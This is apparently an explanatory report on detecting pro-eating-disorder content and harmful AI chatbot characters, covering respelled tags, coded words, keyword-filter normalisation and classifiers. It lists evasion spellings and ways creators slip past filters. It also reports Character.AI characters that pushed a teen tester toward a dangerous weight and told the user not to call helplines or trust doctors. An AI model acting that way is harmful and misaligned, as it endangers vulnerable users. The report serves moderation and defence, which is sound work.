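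The warnings were also unreliable. Moreno and colleagues started from 201 public posts with a misspelled self-harm tag and identified ten ambiguous tags that appeared beside it. Only a third of the relevant tags triggered a warning. One of them grew from about 900,000 search results at the first count to more than 1.5 million at the second.

Georgia Tech reports that the researchers favoured something close to a warning. They suggested keeping the tags searchable, adding links to help organisations on the page they open, and offering recovery-related terms in the search box.

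*Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements* (Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues, 2018) is a better test of this idea. The researchers bought advertisements on Bing in the United States for three weeks in 2016. People who searched for pro-anorexia terms might see a short text advertisement that led either to one of two official sources of information or to a pro-anorexia community that earlier research had associated with less harmful behaviour than its rivals. The researchers then tracked these people's searches over the next few weeks, whether or not they had clicked. Bing showed the advertisements 25,554 times and recorded only 217 clicks.

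| Group | Searches for pro-anorexia content | Searches for self-harm content | Searches for treatment |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Saw a link to an official source (1,676 people) | Down 15% | Down 3% | Fell |
| Saw a link to the selected community (87 people) | Down 34% | Down 37% | Rose |
| Saw no study advertisement (10,000 people) | Up 57% | Up 4% | Rose, but by less |

Only the intervention in the first row resembles a platform's warning, and its results were mixed. People who saw a link to an official source searched less for pro-anorexia content, but they also searched less for treatment, even though a help link is meant to lead people to treatment.

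The second row looks better, but it is based on 87 people. If Bing had divided the advertisements evenly among the three destinations, that group would have been several times larger. People may also have stopped searching because they had found the community and could go straight to it. Yom-Tov and colleagues think this less likely, since searches for treatment rose in the same group. In any case, few platforms would want to send their users to a pro-anorexia site. The comparison with people who saw nothing is also weaker than the word "randomised" suggests, because an advertising auction helped decide who saw a study advertisement.

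These studies don't settle whether bans or warnings work better, but they suggest choosing between them word by word. A word that nearly always promotes eating disorders is a reasonable candidate for a ban. If recovery companions and pro-ED characters both use the word, a help message on searches for it is better than a ban because it does less harm to people looking for support.

### Who adopts the deepest misspellings

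A team that expects new spellings will want to know who writes them. Stewart and colleagues classified Instagram members by how recently they had started posting pro-eating-disorder (pro-ED) content and by how long they kept posting it. Members were newcomers for the first ten weeks after their first pro-ED post and regulars after that. They were committed if their pro-ED posts spanned at least ten weeks in total, and transient if the span was shorter. A member could therefore be a committed newcomer, still in the first ten weeks but with posts that would eventually span ten weeks or more.

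Committed newcomers led the change to new spellings and were 5.1% more likely than transient newcomers to use a variant. Members in general used fewer variants the longer they stayed. The differences in overall variant use were small, but they were larger for spellings furthest from the original. The link between a long stay and variant use was about five times as strong at an edit distance of 4 as at a distance of 1.

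This pattern is unusual. The Instagram members adopted the newest spellings and then dropped them for standard ones, while the next newcomers moved the community's spelling further from the standard. In an earlier study of beer forums, members adopted the words in fashion when they joined and kept using them after the fashion changed.

Stewart and colleagues propose three explanations but test none of them. Newcomers may exaggerate the community's spelling to prove that they belong, or invent a spelling to have a tag of their own. Some apparent newcomers may instead be former users who returned with a more cautious spelling after Instagram closed their earlier accounts.

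Evasion alone doesn't explain the behaviour of the regulars. The bans were still in force, so anyone who respelled only to avoid them had as much reason to do so in the thirtieth week as in the third. Regulars may no longer have needed strangers to find them, because they already had followers, or they may no longer have needed to prove that they belonged. The Twitter comparison suggests that the bans set off the respelling, but people who start respelling to evade a ban can continue doing it to show that they belong.

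The large family of tags also points towards identity. At distances 3 and 4, the most common "misspelling" is the community's name for itself with a number attached. A committed newcomer who adopts that tag most likely wants to join the group that uses it. The result about deep misspellings may therefore partly reflect group membership.

Later research on other platforms also leaves the motive uncertain. *Radicalized by Thinness* (2023), a study of pro-anorexia communities on Twitter, suggests that members used euphemisms probably to avoid moderation, or perhaps to create an insider language. In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) found that altered wording on TikTok had spread to subjects with little risk of removal, where people used it to be creative or to show their politics.

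If evasion drives respelling, each new ban will prompt more respellings. If identity drives it, new spellings will keep appearing even when the platform changes nothing, and a team that updates its list only after a ban will fall behind. Of the three explanations, returning accounts are the easiest to check. Researchers saw only public posts, but a platform can compare a new account's sign-up details with those of accounts it has closed.

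### From hashtags to character names

Some of this should hold for characters, partly because the communities overlap. Graphika found that most people who build pro-ED characters come from existing eating-disorder communities, where respelling is an old habit. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the same habit in current pro-ED videos and notes that the in-group language changes quickly.

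The fall in banned words should also occur on character platforms, but it can be misleading. After a platform blocks a word in character names, the number of names containing it will drop to zero because the form rejects them. That number would be the same whether every creator had given up or switched to a new spelling, so the team also needs to count variant spellings.

New spellings will probably appear faster than they did on Instagram, where users could still post a banned tag and might not notice for some time that searches no longer found it. When a creation form rejects a name, the creator knows at once and can try again. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes users of the game platform's chat sending a filtered word again straight away with altered spelling. A determined creator could test half a dozen spellings in a few minutes. But every refused attempt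 leaves a record, and the name the form finally accepts may show moderators a variant they hadn't thought of.

Users can change the spelling of a banned word only so far before it stops being useful, because tags and names help strangers find a character, and strangers have to recognise the word. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) describe this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*: the more a writer disguises a message, the fewer of its intended readers can follow it. They tested it on false claims about Covid-19, using language models in place of both readers and moderators. Misspelling was a weak disguise. Even with about half of each sentence altered, one small model still flagged more than 80% of the respelled claims. Code words hid the meaning much better, both when a model acted as moderator and when it acted as reader. People who share a community's slang would presumably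 understand code words better than the models did.

Respelling is also a poor sign of harm, probably on character platforms as well. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024) collected 14,816 TikTok posts from December 2016 to April 2023 and found ten tags that seemed designed to evade moderation. All ten were in the cluster of tags about recovery from eating disorders. The researchers watched the videos and found that the five most common of these tags often led to recovery content, with advice and encouragement. One of the other five led to many videos that glorified eating disorders.

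The likely reason is that TikTok had blocked searches for the main recovery tag, which gave people in recovery the same incentive to respell as everyone else. A character platform that bans the name of an illness will give creators of recovery companions that incentive too, and their respelled names will look just like the ones moderators are looking for. A respelled name is therefore a reason to open the character and read its design, but it isn't enough to justify removal.

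The Instagram figures describe posts, so a moderation team shouldn't expect a 52% fall or 40 variants per word on a character platform. A hashtag is useful only when many people adopt it, so successful variants became conventions that researchers could count, whereas a character needs just one creator, whose spelling may never appear again. Moderators may therefore see a long series of one-off respellings, and a single character with thousands of chats may matter more than a hundred that nobody opens. The results about newcomers and likes may not apply to creators either, since they can attract users without adopting a community's habits.

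Character creators also have less need to respell banned words than Instagram users did. Strangers on Instagram found pro-ED posts mainly through hashtags, so a post had to include some version of the word. A character can be shared by link under a harmless-sounding name, with the usual spellings in its personality box. If a platform offers only a fixed menu of tags, creators can't respell them. Respelling is likely to be most common in names and custom tags, among creators who want strangers to find their characters through search.

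A platform can learn more from its own bans than outsiders could learn from Instagram's. Its staff can search for the banned words, including in text that users never see. They can also split a list of words in half at random and block one half a month before the other. If new spellings appear first for the words blocked first, the ban is the likely cause. Moderators can still remove any harmful characters they find that use words the filter doesn't yet block.

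## Recognising harmful designs that never name their subject

A patient team can find a respelled word because it still resembles the original, but a post that avoids the word entirely is harder to find. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, looked for such posts on Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest several years after the companies began restricting pro-ED hashtags.

### Pro-ED posts without hashtags

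Gerrard opened new accounts in the platforms' phone apps. Instagram restricted searches for pro-ED hashtags but not searches for people, so she searched for five pro-ED terms in account names and biographies. She found 96 accounts, 74 of them public, and coded the public accounts' posts by hand. Tumblr let users follow a subject as they would follow a blog. Gerrard followed nine terms, including names of illnesses, and coded 20 posts from each of 50 pro-ED blogs she found this way. She left out blogs that described themselves as pro-recovery.

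| | Accounts | Posts | Posts with a hashtag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instagram | 74 | 1,612 | 561 (35%) |
| Tumblr | 50 | 1,000 | 218 (22%) |
| Total | 124 | 2,612 | 779 (30%) |

A hashtag search would therefore have missed 70% of these posts. Gerrard thinks users left hashtags off largely because they knew platforms watched them. That is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because she had no figures from before the restrictions and no comparison with ordinary accounts, which presumably publish many posts without hashtags too.

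The Instagram users also still used pro-ED terms. They had dropped these terms from one field but kept them in their names or biographies, which is how Gerrard found the accounts. Accounts with no such term in either place could not have entered her Instagram sample, so we cannot tell from it how many there were.

In the posts themselves, Gerrard had to rely on other signs. Many users listed their body measurements and targets in their biographies. Fitness accounts use the same abbreviations, and sometimes only the numbers distinguish them from these accounts. Some users asked for a partner who would help them stay ill, for insults to keep them from eating, or for advice on hiding the illness. Others turned not eating into a public game. Many pictures had a bleached or black-and-white look borrowed from fashion photography. Some users stated in their biographies that their account promoted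 nothing, and some named a back-up account in case the platform closed the first.

Some of these signs are better evidence than others. A request for help in staying ill is close to what a moderation rule forbids, whereas a black-and-white photograph proves almost nothing. Gerrard reads the disclaimers partly as messages to moderators, but a person who sincerely didn't want to promote an eating disorder might write the same sentence. She needed a long time to learn the signs and accepts that she may have misread some, while a paid moderator may have only a few seconds per post.

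The platforms' own recommendation systems found related content with much less input. Gerrard posted nothing, liked nothing and followed no individual users. After she browsed eating-disorder boards on Pinterest, the app suggested similar images and searches about suicide, and Pinterest emailed her more suggestions almost every day. Instagram began recommending similar posts after she saved some. When she followed the name of an illness on Tumblr, the app displayed a message offering support and, below it, an automated message promising to deliver all the best things about that illness.

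Drake (2025) describes much the same thing on X in *Disordered eating, disordered reading*, a study of 252 posts, mainly from X and Tumblr. After Drake used a blank account to follow one pro-ED user and bookmark posts, X recommended more of them.

Gerrard concludes that hashtag restrictions mostly protect curious newcomers, who still depend on search. People already in the community can find content through their feeds. Moderation teams can use the feed as evidence too, because recommendation software can group items by who views them without analysing their text. If the people who used several removed characters all move to the same new one, the platform has a lead that a keyword filter would not have produced.

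### TikTok after it blocked a hashtag

A more recent case shows that a block is hard to interpret without figures from before it. On 2 June 2025 TikTok said it had blocked search results for #SkinnyTok, a weight-loss hashtag. France's digital minister, Clara Chappaz, had taken the matter to the European Commission, according to Tubefilter (2025).

Reports that the block had failed began the day after the ban, when Marie Claire's *TikTok Banned SkinnyTok* described a respelled version of the tag. The head of the charity Beat predicted to the BBC that users would find workarounds (cited in The Washington Times, 2025). Six weeks later, the watchdog Media Matters published *TikTok propelled our account into a pro-eating disorder void* (Little, 2025). Little searched for ordinary weight-loss phrases from a new account, and within a few days its feed was full of pro-ED videos. Little (2026) made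 the same complaint in January in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole*.

None of this evidence measures a change. Marie Claire shows that a respelling existed. Little shows what happened to one account, but gives no count of the videos and no similar test from May. TikTok had blocked search results, which is different from cleaning up the feed, so a bad feed in July doesn't show that the block failed.

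In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) examined the top 25 posts under each of ten hashtags used mainly for recovery from eating disorders. They collected the posts on 22 June 2025, less than three weeks after TikTok's announcement. Half of the 250 posts contained something that reinforced an eating disorder, such as a romantic picture of starvation or a comparison of bodies. Recovery themes appeared in 58.4%, and many posts had both. The sample was TikTok's highest-ranked posts rather than a random selection, and the method was designed more to describe themes than to estimate how common they are. Because the posts were collected only once, the study can't show whether pro-ED posters moved to recovery tags after the block or the posts had looked like this all along. An earlier study that Griffiths and colleagues cite found diet culture in 44.4% of 241 recovery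 posts.

Measurements of change are scarce, partly because of the methods researchers use. According to the review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, researchers in this field most often code a sample of videos for themes, which reveals little about trends unless someone repeats the study later.

Griffiths and colleagues also obtained a month of TikTok data from each of 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders. TikTok had shown each person an average of 5,871 videos, including 139 with recovery tags and 39 with pro-ED tags. People who received more of one kind also received more of the other. The rank correlation was 0.91, and 0.81 after controlling for how many videos each person saw. Because the researchers classified videos by hashtag, the figure of 39 excludes pro-ED videos that had no pro-ED tag.

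In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, an interview study, young people with eating disorders described the same mixture from the user's side. They said that after watching one video, they could not get away from more like it.

People who use pro-eating-disorder characters probably also use recovery companions. If a team looks for harmful characters by listing those that share users with removed ones, the list will contain both kinds, and a moderator will still have to read the designs to tell them apart.

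### Characters that don't match their descriptions

In November 2024 the technology news site Futurism tested characters on Character.AI from an account whose age it had set to 16. Three of them show how the parts of a character can disagree:

| Character | Name | Public description | Behaviour in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss coach | An altered spelling of a shorthand for anorexia | Helps people lose weight and feel good | Encouraged the user towards a dangerously low weight |
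| Second coach | Looks like an ordinary first name | Calls the character anorexic | Took charge of the user's eating and called a healthy weight too high |
| Comforting boyfriend | Offers comfort | Supports people who have eating disorders | Told the user not to call a helpline and not to trust doctors |

A moderator could not have judged all three characters from any single field. In the coaches' public profiles, only the first coach's name and the second coach's description hinted at the subject, and the rest of the text could have belonged to any diet character. The boyfriend's name and description both suggested a recovery companion, and only the conversation showed that the character was harmful. Other characters that presented themselves as recovery experts recommended diets and restrictions instead of professional help.

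A tester can push a character into bad behaviour, but both coaches did some of it unprompted. The first announced in its greeting that it would make the user thin, though the tester did choose the dangerous target it later approved. The second objected to the healthy weight without being asked. The boyfriend's possessiveness is harder to interpret because Futurism could not see the character's hidden instructions. The creator may have written a possessive character, or the model may have made a kind one possessive during the romance. A platform would want to know which, because a creator who wrote a possessive character broke the rule on purpose, while one who wrote a kind character may not know it changed.

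Character.AI said through a public relations firm that it would review the characters on Futurism's list and remove those that broke its terms. It also said that users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day, and that its staff moderated them proactively and in response to reports, using standard and custom blocklists that they regularly expanded. The company then removed some of the characters and left others. Both coaches were removed only after Futurism had named them, by which time users had held more than 13,900 chats with the first. Another character with nearly the same promise in its greeting was still online when the article appeared.

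Futurism found all of these characters with simple keyword searches, so its investigation can't show how many better-disguised characters existed. It does show that blocklists had missed characters whose greetings stated their purpose in plain English.

### What each disguise leaves behind

A harmful character disguised to evade keyword filters must still contain something its intended users can recognise, or they would never find it or get what they wanted from it. A platform's staff can look for these signs in places that outside researchers can't access.

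| Disguise | Evidence that remains | Field or log |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | Resemblance to a listed word; earlier attempts that the form refused | Name, custom tags; log of refused submissions |
| Borrowed innocent words | The other words, tags and characters that appear with them | Tags, bio, greeting; search log |
| Meaning carried by the image | The picture read together with the text; reuse of a picture from a removed character | Image, name, greeting; record of uploads |
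| Harmless description over harmful instructions | The instructions themselves, and the replies | Personality box, scenario, sample dialogue; edit history; chat log |
| Discovery through an outside catalogue | Heavy use with few searches; many visits from one outside site | Visibility setting, links in the bio; log of where visits came from |

Altered spelling is the easiest of these to deal with, since the disguised word is itself the evidence.

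Borrowed words are a different problem because a team can't ban them. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* points out that communities adopt some words because a ban would also affect everyone who uses them innocently. Such words can become common. In a student project described in Purdue University's *Purdue Psychological Sciences undergraduate researcher examines how TikTok may amplify eating disorder content*, a tag seemingly unrelated to food was the fourth most frequent in a set of TikTok videos about disordered eating, appearing 383 times.

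The surrounding text often makes clear what a coded reference means. Drake found that some people tagged posts with the title of a novel about anorexia to avoid censorship and to show which community they belonged to. The novel ends with its narrator accepting treatment, and many readers mention it for ordinary reasons. But the posts in Drake's sample that discussed the book directly were overwhelmingly pro-eating-disorder (pro-ED), and they usually contained another clue, such as a pro-ED tag or a remark that the book was a trigger.

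A platform can look for borrowed words by comparing removed characters with all the others. Suppose a tag appears on 5 of 100 removed characters and on 0.1% of the 10 million characters on the platform. The tag is 50 times as common among the removed characters, so it is well worth investigating. But 10,000 characters have it, and the team knows of only five that were harmful. That is too little evidence to remove the other 9,995, so a moderator should review a sample of them.

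Links between tags can also be misleading. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* (2024) mapped which popular hashtags appeared together on Twitter and TikTok and found eating-disorder tags connected to mainstream ones about dieting and weight loss. A program that flagged every tag linked to a harmful one would therefore also flag harmless content about food and dieting.

The ZAM paper describes videos in which the picture, song and caption are each harmless alone but clearly pro-ED together. It proposes a new dataset and doesn't measure how often this happens. On character platforms, a moderator who sees a character's image and greeting on separate screens may miss a meaning that any user in the community would recognise immediately. These meanings also change over time. Pictures of Korean pop stars were less commonly associated with pro-ED content before the early 2020s, but most characters based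 on those stars are presumably made by ordinary fans.

The paper recommends two kinds of reviewer. People who keep meeting this material, including some in recovery, can explain what a reference currently means, and clinicians can judge whether that meaning encourages an illness. A moderation team could use both for its difficult cases, as long as it doesn't show people in recovery more of the material than they would choose to see.

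Other users and outside researchers may miss harmful instructions hidden behind a harmless description, but the platform's staff can read the instructions themselves. This is a sensible place to start because it doesn't require opening anyone's private conversations. Staff should also keep earlier versions of each design, because a creator can edit a character after a moderator has approved it. If the instructions are as harmless as the description, the character's replies are the only evidence left, as they may have been with Futurism's boyfriend character.

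The last disguise leaves no revealing wording on the platform. Someone can list characters on a website, forum or chat server and describe them there, while each character has a bland name on the platform and, where allowed, an unlisted page. Gerrard's and Futurism's searches would have missed such a character. The platform may still notice that thousands of people are using a character that hardly anyone has searched for. When a person follows a link to the character, the browser often sends the platform the address of the site they came from, and a moderator can visit that site and read the description.

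This evidence has gaps. Many apps don't pass on the address, and a creator with a large following elsewhere will innocently produce the same pattern of visits. An unlisted page doesn't prove harm either, since people also hide characters that embarrass them or that they made for a few friends. If the catalogue offers a copy that people run on their own computers, the platform has no record of those chats.

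## Extending a keyword filter to catch misspellings

A keyword filter can catch many altered spellings if it cleans up the text before comparing it and accepts near matches. Words that look nothing like the banned ones take more work because the team has to find them through the words they appear with, have people check the candidates, and later remove entries that are no longer useful.

### Cleaning up the text

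Normalisation rewrites text in a standard form, so that different spellings of a word become the same. A program converts capitals to lower case, strips accents, and replaces digits, symbols and letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble. It can then merge spellings that sound alike, for example by replacing "y" with "i" and "ks" with "x", and finally collapse repeated letters into one. The words on the list must be normalised in the same way, or a listed word with a double letter would never match.

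A program that looks for misspellings should convert unusual characters rather than discard the words that contain them. *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms* (Rossini and van der Plas, 2026) describes a program that looked for new words in 527 million Reddit posts. It discarded every string that wasn't purely alphabetic, including words that people respell with digits or symbols to evade moderation.

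Collapsing repeated letters turns "thyghgapp" into "thyghgap", which is one edit from "thighgap" instead of two. Replacing the sound-alike letters first does better still, as these old Instagram variants show:

| Variant | Root | Edits before | Normalised form | Edits after |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| thyghgapp | thighgap | 2 | thighgap | 0 |
| thygap | thighgap | 3 | thigap | 2 |
| anarexia | anorexia | 1 | anarexia | 1 |
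| anarexyia | anorexia | 2 | anarexia | 1 |
| anoreksya | anorexia | 3 | anorexia | 0 |
| anaaaaa | ana | 4 | ana | 0 |

The program has to replace letters before collapsing repeated ones, because "anarexyia" has no repeated letter until its "y" becomes an "i". Collapsing first would leave "anarexiia", which is still two edits from the root.

Normalisation also erases differences between harmless words. Collapsing repeated letters turns "good" into "god" and, more awkwardly on a character platform, "Anna" into "ana", which is a first name but also shorthand for anorexia. A milder rule collapses only runs of three or more identical letters, which ordinary English words almost never contain. It still reduces "anaaaaa" to "ana" but leaves "Anna" unchanged. It also leaves the double "p" in "thyghgapp", but the next step can handle one extra letter.

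### Accepting near matches

Approximate matching flags any word within a set number of edits of a listed one. The Instagram variants are a rough guide to where to set the limit. Stewart and colleagues counted 253 of the 672 variants at one edit from the root, 221 at two, 108 at three and 50 at four. Without normalisation, a limit of one edit would therefore catch 38% of the variants, two edits 71%, three 87% and four 94%.

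Those percentages overstate the benefit of a high edit limit. The 221 spellings at two edits appeared in only about 2% of the posts, so allowing a second edit catches little additional content.

A higher limit produces more false matches, especially for short words. "Thing", "think", "then", "than", "this" and "twin" are all one edit from "thin", so a filter that listed "thin" and allowed one edit would flag almost every greeting on the platform.

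The number of edits also doesn't show what kind of change someone made. "Anaaaaa" and "anatips" are both four edits from "ana", but only the first is a respelling. Normalisation separates them by reducing "anaaaaa" to "ana" while leaving "anatips" four edits away. "Anatips" is two words run together, so it needs its own entry or a program that splits strings into known words. Such a program can wrongly flag "banana", which splits into "ban" and "ana".

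Two safeguards remove most of these mistakes. The first is to match short words exactly and allow edits only in longer ones. Rossini and van der Plas checked for misspellings only in words of at least five letters and allowed at most two edits. They wanted to discard misspellings, whereas a moderator wants to find them, but the limits are a sensible starting point for both. The second is to skip approximate matching for any word found in an ordinary dictionary, so that "thing" and "banana" are no longer flagged. Neither safeguard helps with an ordinary word that a community uses as code.

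### How the Instagram researchers built their list

The 2016 study by Chancellor and colleagues, the source of these variants, is also a good model for building a word list. The researchers started with nine seed tags that Instagram hadn't banned and collected posts containing them for 30 days. About 234,000 other tags appeared alongside the seeds, and 222 of them passed a 1% frequency threshold. The researchers then manually removed ambiguous tags, such as "fat", and tags about recovery, which left 72. Because this step removed two thirds of the frequent tags, a team that automatically banned every word often found beside a known one would mostly ban the wrong words.

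The 72 tags matched over 8 million posts. Three tags were ambiguous, so the researchers kept a post with one of them only if it also had a second relevant tag. This step and the removal of posts with recovery tags left 6.5 million posts. A character platform can use the same rule for ambiguous terms. It would ignore "Ana" alone in a character's name, but send the design to a moderator if the greeting also contained another listed term.

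To find respellings, the researchers wrote a broad regular expression, a pattern that can match many strings, for each of the 17 popular tags that Instagram had restricted. One for "thighgap" might accept "i" or "y" in the middle and any number of "p"s at the end. Two raters checked the tags that the patterns matched, and their agreement was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But they were judging whether a tag was a form of the original tag, which is much easier than judging whether a post is harmful.

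The two searches complement each other because a 1% threshold discards rare tags, including nearly every new spelling, and the patterns recover those that still resemble a root. Both searches miss rare words that don't resemble anything on the list.

Later work has reused both ideas. *Radicalized by Thinness* linked Twitter hashtags that appeared together in at least 100 tweets, and the pro-ED tags formed their own cluster in the resulting network of 521 tags. The rule-writing tool in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) generates patterns automatically because people struggle to think of every variant. It also allows exceptions, so a team could exempt any text containing "recovery", but creators of harmful characters would soon learn to add that word.

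### Finding words that look unrelated

Word embeddings offer a way to find terms that share no letters with the banned ones. A program reads a large amount of text and gives each word a list of numbers, often a hundred or more. It adjusts the numbers until words with similar neighbours have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

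similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the words are unrelated. The team supplies known terms as seeds and searches for the words nearest to them. A code word should appear among these nearby words, because people use it in similar sentences to the word it replaces.

The method has done badly in tests. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) used it to look for dog whistles, phrases with a hidden political meaning that is often racist. They used word2vec to retrieve the ten words closest to each seed, then the ten closest to each of those, and so on. The best F0.5 score (similar to F1, but with more weight on precision) was 6% on a set of Reddit posts that all contained a dog whistle. It was about 2% on a more realistic set from Twitter, where most of the words retrieved were variants of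 the seeds. The method therefore did poorly at discovering code words, but it might be useful to a team looking for respellings.

Sasse and colleagues did better by comparing whole posts. Their system finds the posts closest in meaning to those that contain a seed, then extracts likely terms from the posts it finds. It scored 23% on the Reddit set but still under 5% on Twitter, even though one in seven of the Twitter posts contained a dog whistle, which is surely a far higher share than on an ordinary platform. One version used a language model to list the coded terms. It found 60% of those hidden in the Twitter set, but fewer than one in 100 of its suggestions were correct. Recent terms were hard to find, and none of the methods detected emoji used as code.

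Those were small language models, and newer ones are much better at detecting coded language. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 45% of which contained coded language. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and each model did best when its instructions listed eleven general ways of disguising meaning. A method based on similarity to seed words had an F1 score of 0.51. Its accuracy was 51.5%, lower than the 55% it would have reached by labeling every post as not coded.

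These scores are for spotting coded posts, which is easier than compiling a list of new terms. Precision would fall on a platform where coded posts are rare. With the longer instructions, one model marked 62% of the coded expressions instead of 48%, but its precision fell from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend such a detector for early screening and warn against using it for automatic enforcement.

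### Checking candidates and retiring entries

Someone has to read the candidates, however a team finds them. Rossini and van der Plas began with 124.6 million distinct strings, and their program cut these to 1,021, few enough for one of the researchers to read them all. The researcher judged 599 to be real new words or names, so 41% were still wrong after every automatic stage.

The program also missed 33 of the 53 new words that dictionaries and similar sources had recorded, mainly because those words already existed in another sense or as someone's name. Borrowed code words can evade detection for the same reason.

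The program used word frequency to restore real words that it had dismissed as misspellings. It first classified "vtuber" (a YouTuber who performs as an animated figure) as a misspelling of "tuber", but restored it because it occurred 41,024 times, far too often for an accident. Rossini and van der Plas suggest also requiring a word to appear in several communities, since a single community can repeat the same error. A moderation team could count creators instead of communities, and review an odd spelling used by twenty creators before one that a single creator has used in twenty characters.

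Reviewers should see each candidate word in several real designs rather than on its own. They can then block it, send designs that contain it for review, treat it as a match only when another listed term also appears, or ignore it. Recording the ignored words saves the next reviewer from judging them again.

A new filter entry also needs testing before it takes effect. *ModSandbox* (2022) reports that moderators have trouble predicting what a keyword rule will catch and noticing its false positives afterwards. Its tool runs a rule on existing posts and points out likely mistakes. FilterBuddy, a tool for YouTube creators, gives a similar preview and lets people build on one another's lists, according to Rutgers' *FilterBuddy tool is designed to protect minority content creators from online hate*. A character platform can run the same test on the millions of designs it already stores.

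Keeping a filter up to date is tedious. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of how disabled people deal with online hate, one creator described "constantly updating" her filters with new variations of the same phrase. Other participants complained that filters hid harmless comments and let hateful ones through.

No established method exists for retiring entries, so a team has to make its own rules. It could store the date, the reason and an example with each entry, and check every few months how many of the entry's flags moderators upheld. The team should remove an entry whose flags are now mostly wrong, because the word has probably changed its meaning or other people have started using it. An entry with no flags needs a closer look. Creators may have abandoned the word, or the creation form may still be blocking it every day, which would appear only in the log of refused submissions.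 The team can move retired words to a watch list in case they return.

It is safer to match confirmed variants exactly and allow edits only from the root term. If the team lists "thyghgapp", which is already two edits from "thighgap", and allows two more, the filter will match strings up to four edits from the root.

### What a better filter can and cannot do

Even with these additions, a keyword filter takes so little compute that it can run on every field of every design. A moderator can still show a creator which word matched, and can add a new spelling the day it appears.

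The filter still can't distinguish between different reasons for using a word. Bickham and colleagues found that people in recovery respell words too, so a filter that catches more misspellings will also catch more recovery companions. It also can't scan a character's image, and a design whose instructions describe a partner taking away the user's plate may contain no listed word in any spelling. So for most entries, a match should only send the character to a moderator.

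### Whether to publish the list

Cory Doctorow argues for open moderation rules in Pluralistic's *como is infosec* (2022). He compares secret rules to a lock whose maker hides its design. Skilled attackers find the weaknesses anyway, while the people who rely on the lock never learn about them.

Users can learn much of a filter's list by seeing what it blocks. According to *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Roblox replaces unsafe text with hash signs and often masks only part of a message, so the sender can see which words caused the problem. A character creation form that rejects a name reveals almost as much.

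A person who is ill, or simply curious, could use a published word list about eating disorders as search terms, including on platforms that don't block them. Creators trying to evade the filter could also consult the list instead of testing the filter word by word. Firoozfar and colleagues had a similar worry about their own work and described the most sensitive disguises only in general terms.

Public blocklists on Mastodon and similar networks suggest a way to make moderation accountable. They name servers rather than words, so publishing them is less likely to teach people how to evade them. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) describes one whose maintainers document the evidence for their decisions and take community feedback. Another draws partly on private lists, which makes it harder to check.

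A character platform could keep the filter's words private but publish the rule they enforce, the number of entries, how often moderators overturn a match, and how to appeal. Outside researchers and eating-disorder specialists could inspect the full list in confidence. When the filter rejects a character, the platform should still tell the creator which word caused it, even though this reveals one entry. Otherwise, someone building a recovery companion would have to guess.

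## Classifying the whole character design

Because a keyword filter can't detect why a design uses a word, a platform also needs a classifier that evaluates all the fields of a design together. Researchers built early versions for pro-eating-disorder posts in 2016 and 2017, using material that Instagram and Tumblr had removed.

### Learning from past removals

Chancellor, Lin and De Choudhury (2016), in *This Post Will Just Get Taken Down*, studied Instagram. *Multimodal Classification of Moderated Online Pro-Eating Disorder Content*, which Chancellor published with other colleagues in 2017, covered Tumblr and added the photographs. Fardouly, Crosby and Sukunesan (2022), in *Potential benefits and limitations of machine learning*, summarise both studies:

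| | Instagram, 2016 | Tumblr, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 62,000 posts, some removed and some still public | 877,000 photo posts, of which Tumblr had removed 569 |
| Label to predict | Removed or still public | Removed or still public |
| Features | Hashtags and captions | Text, hashtags and photographs |
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Deep neural network |
| Accuracy | 69% | 89% |

Logistic regression gives each feature, such as a hashtag, a weight. It adds up the weights of the features that a post has and converts the total into a probability of removal:

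probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher totals bring it closer to 1. A deep neural network passes the features through many layers of calculation, so it can respond to combinations, such as a picture that is harmful only with a certain caption.

The gap between 69% and 89% doesn't show that photographs help, because the platforms, posts and model types all differed. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Tumblr had removed fewer than 0.1% of the posts, so always predicting "still public" would have been more than 99.9% accurate. The 89% presumably comes from a test set with a much larger share of removed posts. Recall is more informative, and *Characterization of Anorexia Nervosa on Social Media* reports 84% recall for the Tumblr classifier.

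The labels are a bigger problem than the scores. Both classifiers learned to predict a company's moderation decisions, so harmful posts that nobody had noticed counted as acceptable and harmless posts that a moderator had deleted by mistake counted as harmful. *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications* reports that the removed Instagram posts were associated with a higher risk of self-harm and suicide, but that finding doesn't cover the harmful posts Instagram had missed.

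A platform's moderation labels can miss many unsafe posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) classified 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, using the platform's own rules. The sample was split equally between random posts, posts that already had a Bluesky moderation label, unlabelled posts that closely resembled them, and posts from verified organisations. The researchers judged 83.7% of the labelled posts and 34.6% of the similar unlabelled posts unsafe. A classifier trained on Bluesky's decisions would therefore have learned that about a third of these similar posts were safe when they weren't.

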